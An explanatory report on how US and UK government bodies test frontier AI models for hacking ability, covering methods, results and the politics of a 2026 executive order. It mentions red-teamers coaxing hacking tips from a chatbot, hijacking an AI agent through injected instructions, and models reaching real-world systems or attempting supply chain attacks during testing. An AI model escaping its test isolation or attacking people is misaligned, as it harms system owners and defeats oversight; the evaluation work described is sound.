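# Government-run evaluation of AI models for cyber capabilities and trust in it

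## What is a government cyber evaluation of an AI model?

A government cyber evaluation is a structured test in which a state body measures how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, or defend those systems. These evaluations cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which power products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the public or outside partners can use the model. In the United States and Britain, the developer (the company that trains the model) decides whether to allow the evaluation.

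No fixed line separates frontier models from other models. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), Britain's AI Security Institute explained that it chooses systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It uses the amount of computing power used in training as a rough guide, since more computing power tends to produce a more capable model. The institute acknowledged that this approach could miss other systems that pose a risk.

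### What hacking ability means

Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some of them affect security. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended, such as leak data or crash. An exploit is the code or sequence of inputs that uses the flaw. Finding a vulnerability does not always lead to an exploit, and a single flaw is often too weak to be much use on its own.

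Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the model Claude Mythos Preview, gives examples of both skills. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. It also found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, and chained them together so that someone with an ordinary user account could take complete control of the machine. Specialists call flaws like these zero-days because the software's developers do not yet know of them and have had no time to fix them.

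A real attack rarely ends with one machine. The intruder explores it, collects passwords, uses them to reach the next computer, and repeats this until they reach something valuable. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes such operations as dozens of steps across many machines and sections of a network, which take human experts hours, days or weeks. An AI model might be good at finding flaws but still fail to complete a task that long, so evaluators test separately whether it can move through a network.

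All of these skills are dual use, meaning that they serve both attackers and defenders. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it, and they often write an exploit to prove that it is serious. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks and report what they find. The owner's permission and what happens to the findings separate this work from crime, and neither is a property of the model. Whether a high score in a cyber evaluation is good or bad news therefore depends on who can use the model and how soon the people responsible for vulnerable software can repair it.

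### Who takes part

The Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), houses the civilian tester in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, its cyber team evaluates models on vulnerability research, exploit development and the automation of hacking work. CAISI was originally called the US AI Safety Institute. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a further change of name, to "Super Intelligence", after a presidential order in September 2026. That change added the extra S in the careers page's title, but most documents about the center's work use the older name, CAISI.

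The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and protects US national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the NSA's director decide which models pass a classified threshold of hacking ability. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, leads the cyber defence of civilian federal agencies and helps operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and utilities, protect themselves. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy across these agencies.

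Britain's tester is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a civilian body with roughly 100 employees recruited from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). GCHQ, the country's intelligence, security and cyber agency, is the nearest British counterpart of the NSA. Its public-facing arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises companies and citizens on protecting themselves. UK AISI is not part of GCHQ or the NCSC, but it works with the NCSC and the wider national security agencies.

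### One evaluation from start to finish

Developers tend to finish a model shortly before they want to release it, so UK AISI designs its experiments, has them reviewed, and drafts the form of the report before it gets access to the model. It also gives each company and each testing exercise a code name, and allows only a named list of staff to know about the exercise, because a model under test is a commercial secret and notes on how to get dangerous help out of it are sensitive.

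Then the developer opens access, usually to more than one version of the model. A released model has safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse or block harmful requests. Testing with the safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer could get out of the product, while testing with them off measures what the model could do if somebody got around them. The Star reported in May 2026 that UK AISI's red team, the staff who play the attacker, coaxed hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic described supplying versions that ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected.

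Besides access to the model, UK AISI asks for technical discussions with the people who know the model best, and for the results of the company's own tests to help calibrate its own. It also wants to keep its test tasks private, so it has sought guarantees that the developer will not log the testing. A company that knew the tasks could train its next model on them, even by accident, and the tasks would then measure very little.

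The tests range from short puzzles to attacks on a cyber range, a simulated computer network. How long they take depends on how alarming the early results are. In 2024, the AI Security Institute said a quick automated round took a few days of testing, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. A deep assessment by human experts could take several weeks, which a developer in a hurry may not allow.

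The findings go to two audiences. UK AISI gives the purpose of its joint work with companies as [twofold](placeholder)

 in the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*: to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks, and to help developers make their systems more secure. The second purpose explains why the developer normally hears the results early enough to act on them. In OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company recounted how CAISI found two unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI first thought them useless to an attacker, then combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI itself, and got an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This was a test of the product's own security, which is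 a different matter from the model's ability to hack others, but the reporting works the same way. The story is also one that OpenAI chose to tell, and companies have less reason to publicise findings that they disputed or left alone.

Government evaluators do not have to publish their results. The American and British institutes published a joint assessment of an OpenAI model as early as December 2024, in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. But by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, and its agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings. UK AISI also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

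Neither institute can order a company to change or withhold a model. The developer may strengthen the safeguards, limit access, delay the release, or go ahead as planned. It may also skip the test. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic declined to give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A good result does not certify a model as safe, and UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for an evaluation to do so.

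### Why April 2026 changed the subject

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could look for flaws in their own systems first. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing. On 13 April it published its results, reporting that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated takeover of a corporate network.

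A private company had decided alone who could have a tool that could affect every government's networks. The US administration was badly placed to respond. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, President Trump had rescinded his predecessor's AI order, which required developers to submit the results of their internal safety tests, on his first day in office, and the Pentagon had recently declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Within a month the White House was weighing a formal role in vetting new models. The Office of the National Cyber Director was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Cybersecurity Dive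 called a significant reversal for the administration. The executive order followed in June.

Sceptics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) noted. That is a fair argument against treating Mythos as unique, but it does little to ease the policy worry. If a competitor reached the same level within weeks, one company's restraint gives defenders very little extra time, and governments have more reason to want their own measurements.

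### Competence, independence and candour

Those measurements are useful only to people who have reason to believe them. In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that trust is merely a response, and that we should instead judge trustworthiness, by looking at competence, honesty and reliability. Outsiders can rarely observe an evaluator's honesty directly, but they can often find out who has power over the evaluator and how much it discloses. For AI testing, it therefore makes sense to ask about the evaluator's competence, independence and candour.

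Competence is the ability to measure a model's capabilities accurately. An evaluator without enough skill, time or computing power may miss an ability that a determined attacker would bring out. Competence depends partly on funding. The British government has backed UK AISI with £360 million, while CAISI was to receive about $10 million in 2026, though the American figure covers only one year. Competence also depends on knowledge of real attackers, which intelligence agencies have and most laboratories lack. Devin Lynch, a former official at the Office of the National Cyber Director, wrote on LinkedIn that capability assessments "are only as good as the threat models behind them", meaning the assumptions about who would attack and how.

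An evaluator is independent if it can choose tests, reach conclusions and report them without pressure from those who have a stake in the result. The most obvious source of pressure is the developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) gathers earlier research showing that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing it. Evaluators may also have a financial stake. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that many experts own shares in AI companies. Ian Hogarth, the chair of UK AISI, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining. Governments have stakes too. CAISI's mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, combines testing with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, and an agency that breaks into foreign networks could use a model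 with strong hacking skills in its own operations.

Candour means telling others what the evaluator tested, what it found and how far the finding applies. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default, so that others can judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, repeat it. It exempts details that would help attackers or spoil the test. UK AISI did well by this standard in its report on Mythos Preview. It warned that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result could not show whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The US government has been less forthcoming. It finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models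 remains hidden*.

An evaluator can do well on one criterion and badly on another. An intelligence agency may know more about real attacks than anyone else but be unable to show its evidence. A university group may publish all its tasks and scores but never be able to test the model with its safeguards off.

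## How is a model's hacking ability measured?

UK AISI has measured the hacking ability of AI models since 2023 and has changed its methods several times as models became too capable for them. It began by questioning models in a chat window, moved on to short hacking puzzles, and then built simulated networks. Other testers use benchmarks based on real software. Each method measures something different, and a model that does well on one may do badly on another.

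### Capture-the-flag tasks

The simplest tests come from hacking competitions. In a capture-the-flag task, the organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or website. The model can run commands and inspect the target, and it succeeds if it finds the flag. A computer can check whether the flag is correct, so evaluators can run many attempts.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its tasks into four levels, from those a technical non-expert could manage to those that need an expert. At the top two levels, it runs each model five times, with up to 50 million tokens (the short chunks of text a model reads and writes). No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at that level.

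These tasks test one skill at a time and leave out much of what makes hacking difficult. The player knows that a weakness exists and roughly where it is, whereas a real attacker has to decide where to look and when to give up. Ghanem (2025) added in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the tasks lack realism and complexity and poorly represent the monitoring that defenders use. People also post solutions to public challenges online, so the solutions may be in a model's training data.

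### Exploit-development benchmarks

An exploit-development benchmark tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. The score depends on what the attack achieves, such as running the attacker's own code on someone else's machine or gaining administrator privileges. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of this kind. ExploitBench can therefore no longer distinguish that model from a better one.

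Irregular, a testing lab that works closely with governments and with developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, released a new benchmark in late June 2026. It measures whether a model can run code remotely, raise its own privileges or reach a restricted network, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite sets objectives like these on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium ones and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones. Neither model solved an Elite challenge.

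That is a large improvement, but the difficulty labels don't predict the scores very well. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The groups may be small, or models may find different things hard than human experts do. Either way, the zero on Elite challenges is weak evidence that the next model will also fail them.

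Testing on real software also makes scores harder to interpret. Nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a program contains, so a model that finds three might have found most of them or hardly any. Once the vendor fixes those flaws, the next model is tested on a changed program.

### Cyber ranges

Cyber ranges test whether a model can use these skills in sequence. UK AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance (finding out which machines exist and what they run) to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, and evaluators record how many steps it completes.

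Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, averaged 16 steps per attempt over ten attempts and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three times out of ten. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished three attempts out of ten, and that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six. The newer version was a later checkpoint, meaning a snapshot of the same model after more training. Anthropic had given it to the institute without releasing a new model in between.

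The steps differ in difficulty, and an intruder who stops at step 22 has not taken over the network, so an average of 22 steps does not mean that a model can do two-thirds of an attack. The order of the steps matters too. UK AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure revealed almost nothing about its ability to attack industrial systems. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

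Both ranges are small and undefended. UK AISI had warned in April that such ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

### Time horizons

A time horizon converts scores on many tasks into a single length of time. Evaluators first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then run the model on all the tasks and work out the task length at which it succeeds at a chosen rate, which is 80% for UK AISI. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's test suite. The model itself may take much more or less than 16 minutes.

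The research non-profit METR, which uses the same approach for software engineering, fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β controls how steeply reliability falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The same model can then have a horizon of four hours at 50% reliability or one hour at 80%, depending on which level the evaluator chooses.

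UK AISI uses horizons mainly to track the pace of progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. That was when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the earlier rate and about 94 minutes at the revised one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and the institute said it was unclear whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

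Leaving out any single model keeps the estimated doubling time before Mythos Preview between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The human completion times used in the calculation are less reliable. Experts made timed attempts at just over a third of the tasks, and UK AISI relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or longer, and few people have made timed attempts at them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the suite can no longer measure the upper limit of its ability.

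Other groups have found similar rates. METR's data imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals and found that offensive cyber ability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. This is good evidence that progress is fast, but the three estimates are not fully independent, because they all rely on human completion times and would share any fault in that method. Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for models, which struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that take people hours.

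### Token budgets and elicitation

Each score describes how a model performed in a particular set-up. The score can change a great deal with elicitation, which is the effort, tools and computing budget that testers use to bring out the model's full ability.

The number of tokens is the easiest part to vary. More tokens let a model try more ideas, check its work and recover from mistakes. UK AISI caps its time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens per task to compare new models with old ones. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under that cap, and all six every time without it. On the ranges, the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that models would probably keep improving beyond that.

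Recent models gain the most from a larger budget, so a tight cap hides more of a new model's ability than of an old one's and may make progress look slower than it is. UK AISI accepts this because uncapped success rates are now too high for it to calculate a horizon. The cap is sensible for tracking a trend, but anyone who wants to know what an attacker could do today needs the uncapped result.

Testers can also improve the scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands, keep notes and use tools. UK AISI keeps its scaffold for these tests simple. David Slater, co-founder of Armadin, a company that sells AI-driven attack testing, told Axios that additional training and human expertise had taken its AI agents past every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater has a commercial reason to call public benchmarks "useless", but UK AISI's figures support the basic point that a well-prepared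 attacker can get more out of a model than a quick standard test does.

Government testers often have little time to match that effort. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched the model the following week. A criminal group or foreign intelligence service could spend months improving its tools.

### Why tests saturate

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to 100% that it can no longer rank them. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, says that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." One reason is that hacking ability improves even when developers aren't aiming for it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI sees this ability increasingly as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. Good tests also take so long to build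 that several new models may appear before a test is ready.

Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest range, took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. Unlike in earlier ranges, the designers left no weak route for models to find, so a model had to discover its own way through a network that followed many standard defensive practices.

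The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately managed Windows networks, for corporate, management and research work. Protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that watches individual machines for malicious activity. The model starts on a computer that can reach the network but has no login details for it. Its goal is to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the research network's main administrator password, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. UK AISI gave the models this goal and no further guidance.

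GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though UK AISI noted that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have helped it. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges.

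| Model | Range | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
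| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy went from impossible to saturated with no scores in between. Its success rates therefore show that the Astra models are better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not by how much, and they cannot separate the two Astra models, which still differ in cost and speed. Many headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, also gave median times and costs of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

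The conditions favoured the models in several ways. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. No security team was watching the network or responding to alarms. The testers had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets in a computer's memory, because it did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked security updates released from September 2026 onwards.

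The most serious problem was a misconfigured router. It let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. UK AISI concluded that the models had in effect started with a foothold. The result is therefore strong evidence that they can take over a network from within, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

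Other conditions may have held the models back. They had no internet access, so they could not look up techniques or download tools. The range had no real employees to trick and none of the forgotten old systems that often give attackers a way in. UK AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", which seems right for the models' raw ability in this kind of network, but they might do worse against a company with an alert security team.

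Whether the result crosses a danger threshold depends on whose threshold is used. One way a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber capability is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. UK AISI said that Zero Energy supported that rating. Meta's threshold instead refers to a corporate-scale network that follows best practice, such as full patching, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Zero Energy was smaller than most corporate networks and lacked recent patches, so the same result might not meet Meta's threshold. The Forum acknowledges that companies have not agreed on what best practice means.

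### What ten failures can hide

UK AISI usually runs a model about ten times on a cyber range, which is enough to show that an attack is possible but not to rule it out.

Take Claude Opus 4.6, which failed all ten of its attempts at The Last Ones. Suppose that it has some fixed chance p of completing the range, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of ten failures in a row is then (1 − p)^10. To find the highest value of p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

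(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A model that fails all ten runs may still have a true success rate of up to about 26%. Ten runs would quite often miss less capable models that are still dangerous. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 35% chance of failing all ten, but an attacker who ran it 30 times, perhaps against 30 equally weak targets, would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

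A rule that treats a model as dangerous only if it completes the test can therefore miss a capable one. This matters for any policy that depends on a threshold, including the classified threshold in the US executive order. More runs would help. It takes 59 failures in a row to bring the upper limit on the model's success rate down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%. If each run cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy, 59 runs would cost about $10,000. A government can afford that, so having only a few days of access to the model may limit testing more than money does.

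Evaluators can also consider how many steps a model completed, not just whether it passed or failed. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only half the steps on average, which makes a true success rate near 26% less likely than the number of failures alone suggests. A model that failed ten times but reached step 31 each time would be far more worrying.

Small samples also make it harder to compare models that succeed. Three completions out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good at The Last Ones, a gap at least as wide as three against six would still have appeared more than a third of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which is better evidence that it had improved. The Zero Energy result is less uncertain, since 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true rate of at least 78% under the test's conditions.

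### Scores and real networks

The highest scores come from models without safeguards, which ordinary customers do not get. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most ranges cannot measure the difference that defenders make. In August 2026, CISA published the results of an exercise in which its human red team attacked two critical infrastructure organisations at the same time with the same methods. At one, staff caught the first malicious file and took the affected machines off the network within 20 minutes. At the other, nobody responded, and the red team read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). On a range without defenders, the attackers would get the same score in both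 cases. The red team still took control of the Windows network at both organisations eventually, so an alert security team does not guarantee safety.

The exercise also makes Zero Energy's router mistake seem less artificial. One of the organisations was running a web application with its default passwords, which gave the red team a way in. Real networks contain many errors like this. An attacker would exploit such an error, but testers need to know about it to interpret their results.

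Most of these tests also leave out the human attacker. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers worry mainly about models that carry out attacks by themselves and models that help people with little expertise carry out attacks they could not manage alone. Ranges measure the first kind of risk. Zero Energy did not measure how much the models would help a person, and a model that gets stuck might succeed with a few hints from someone who knows what to try next. The Forum also notes that companies' thresholds seldom cover help for highly skilled attackers, who may be able to do the most damage.

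British officials have also started to test models on real systems. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses UK AISI, cautions that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model can find and fix real flaws. The government ran weekly sessions in which staff used frontier models to scan its public code. UK AISI spent two weeks using models to look for mistakes in a copy of its own cloud platform, and found and fixed several. Such projects give better evidence of a model's usefulness to defenders, but they are hard to repeat with the next model because staff have already fixed the flaws.

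More realistic tests also make it more likely that a model will reach real-world systems, so evaluators have to isolate it more carefully. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached such systems during security evaluations, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

So far, attacks have not followed the scores closely. In late September, five months after Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and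 run. One open-weight model that UK AISI tested was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. A high score for a new frontier model is therefore a better guide to what attackers may be able to do cheaply within a year than to the damage they are doing now.

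## How did the NSA gain its role in US testing?

In early May 2026 CAISI was the US government's lead tester of frontier models. A month later President Trump signed an order that let the NSA's director set the threshold for special handling of a model and left CAISI's parent agency, NIST, with a consulting role. The text of the order is public, but most accounts of the bargaining behind it come from anonymous officials, and they don't always agree.

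### CAISI in the spring of 2026

The Commerce Department created CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions. When the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that national security had served as a guise for censorship and regulation (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Observers expected the center to turn from safety to speeding up American AI. But it kept testing models and published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

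In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* linked the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Chris Fall replaced Burns. By 5 May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, and that day it announced the agreements that brought the number of leading American developers it partnered with to five.

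The announcement stayed on NIST's website for only a few days. Gold reported in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the White House had asked for its removal because it would conflict with an executive order that Trump planned to sign. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies. If that account is right, the government's most experienced testers of frontier models had little chance to argue their case while others decided who should lead the testing.

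### The dispute over who should lead

The Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, wanted a large AI evaluation center inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's spy agencies. Commerce officials objected, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, because they feared that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would come to see safety testing as a weapon. Pro-industry aides formed a third side in the dispute, which one person involved called a "knife fight". They opposed any regulation that might slow American companies down.

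Mythos Preview had strengthened the national security officials' position. They argued that intelligence agencies should examine, before release, any model this good at finding and exploiting flaws. The NSA was already testing Mythos by mid-May, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). The headline quotes Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee.

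Himes's point is hard to dispute, but it only supports giving the NSA access. An agency can study a model and learn to defend against it without deciding how the rest of the government should classify it. Himes wanted the Commerce Department to have a role too.

Commerce's first objection was plausible but untested. The NSA's work on Mythos suggests that involving a spy agency does not always end cooperation. But Anthropic was a poor test case, because its fight with the Pentagon gave it strong reasons to stay on good terms with the rest of the government.

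### The order Trump called off

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with technology executives present. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) described a leaked draft in which the NSA would lead a classified benchmarking process. Developers could have volunteered their models for review before release, and CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reported that the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies would have had 90 days to test them.

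The Next Web described the draft differently, reporting that it would have given CAISI a formal mandate and imposed reporting requirements on developers. Frazier and Rozenshtein's account is more likely to be accurate, because they quoted the draft directly and their description closely matches the order Trump eventually signed. Their account implies that the NSA had secured its role by 21 May, before the quarrel that stopped the signing.

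That quarrel was about regulation. The White House cancelled the ceremony roughly three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. David Sacks, who had been Trump's chief AI adviser until March, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry feared a voluntary review would become a licensing system and help China catch up. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

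The 90-day window was a burden. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every model stayed for the full window, the government would have about six under review at any time. A 30-day window would reduce that to two.

An industry source told Axios it was also unclear why the Treasury should lead on finding and fixing security flaws, which CISA and NIST usually did. The source added that it was unclear whether a company that had given its model to the US government could share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests.

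Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The clearest change was the cut in the window from 90 days to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* says Sacks obtained that cut and kept the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it compulsory. It also says he and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had pressed for a sentence ruling out mandatory licensing. The leaked May draft already contained that sentence, so Sacks can't have won it after the cancellation. None of the reported bargaining concerned the NSA.

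### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which covers the testing of frontier models, gave three departments 60 days to set up the process: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) through the NSA's director, and Homeland Security through CISA's director. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, and the Commerce Department through NIST's director. The section does not name CAISI.

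| Body | Designing the benchmark and framework | Setting the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Shares the lead | Decides |
| CISA | Shares the lead | Must be consulted |
| Treasury | Shares the lead | Not named |
| National Cyber Director | Must be consulted | Must be consulted |
| Science and technology assistant | Must be consulted | Must be consulted |
| NIST | Must be consulted | Not named |

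**Clause (a)** requires the agencies to develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process for assessing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the officials in the table's last column and others from the Department of War. NIST therefore has a role in designing the process but no guaranteed role in setting the threshold.

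Read strictly, the order gives the director the power to set the threshold but does not name the official who applies it to a particular model. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took the director's power to include designating models. The difference may matter little in practice, because the threshold is classified and other agencies and developers would find it hard to challenge the NSA's view of a borderline case. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company has no right to learn how its model scored.

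Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as a covered frontier model. The developer can then give the government access to that model, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. The developer and the government can also jointly choose the trusted partners that will get early access.

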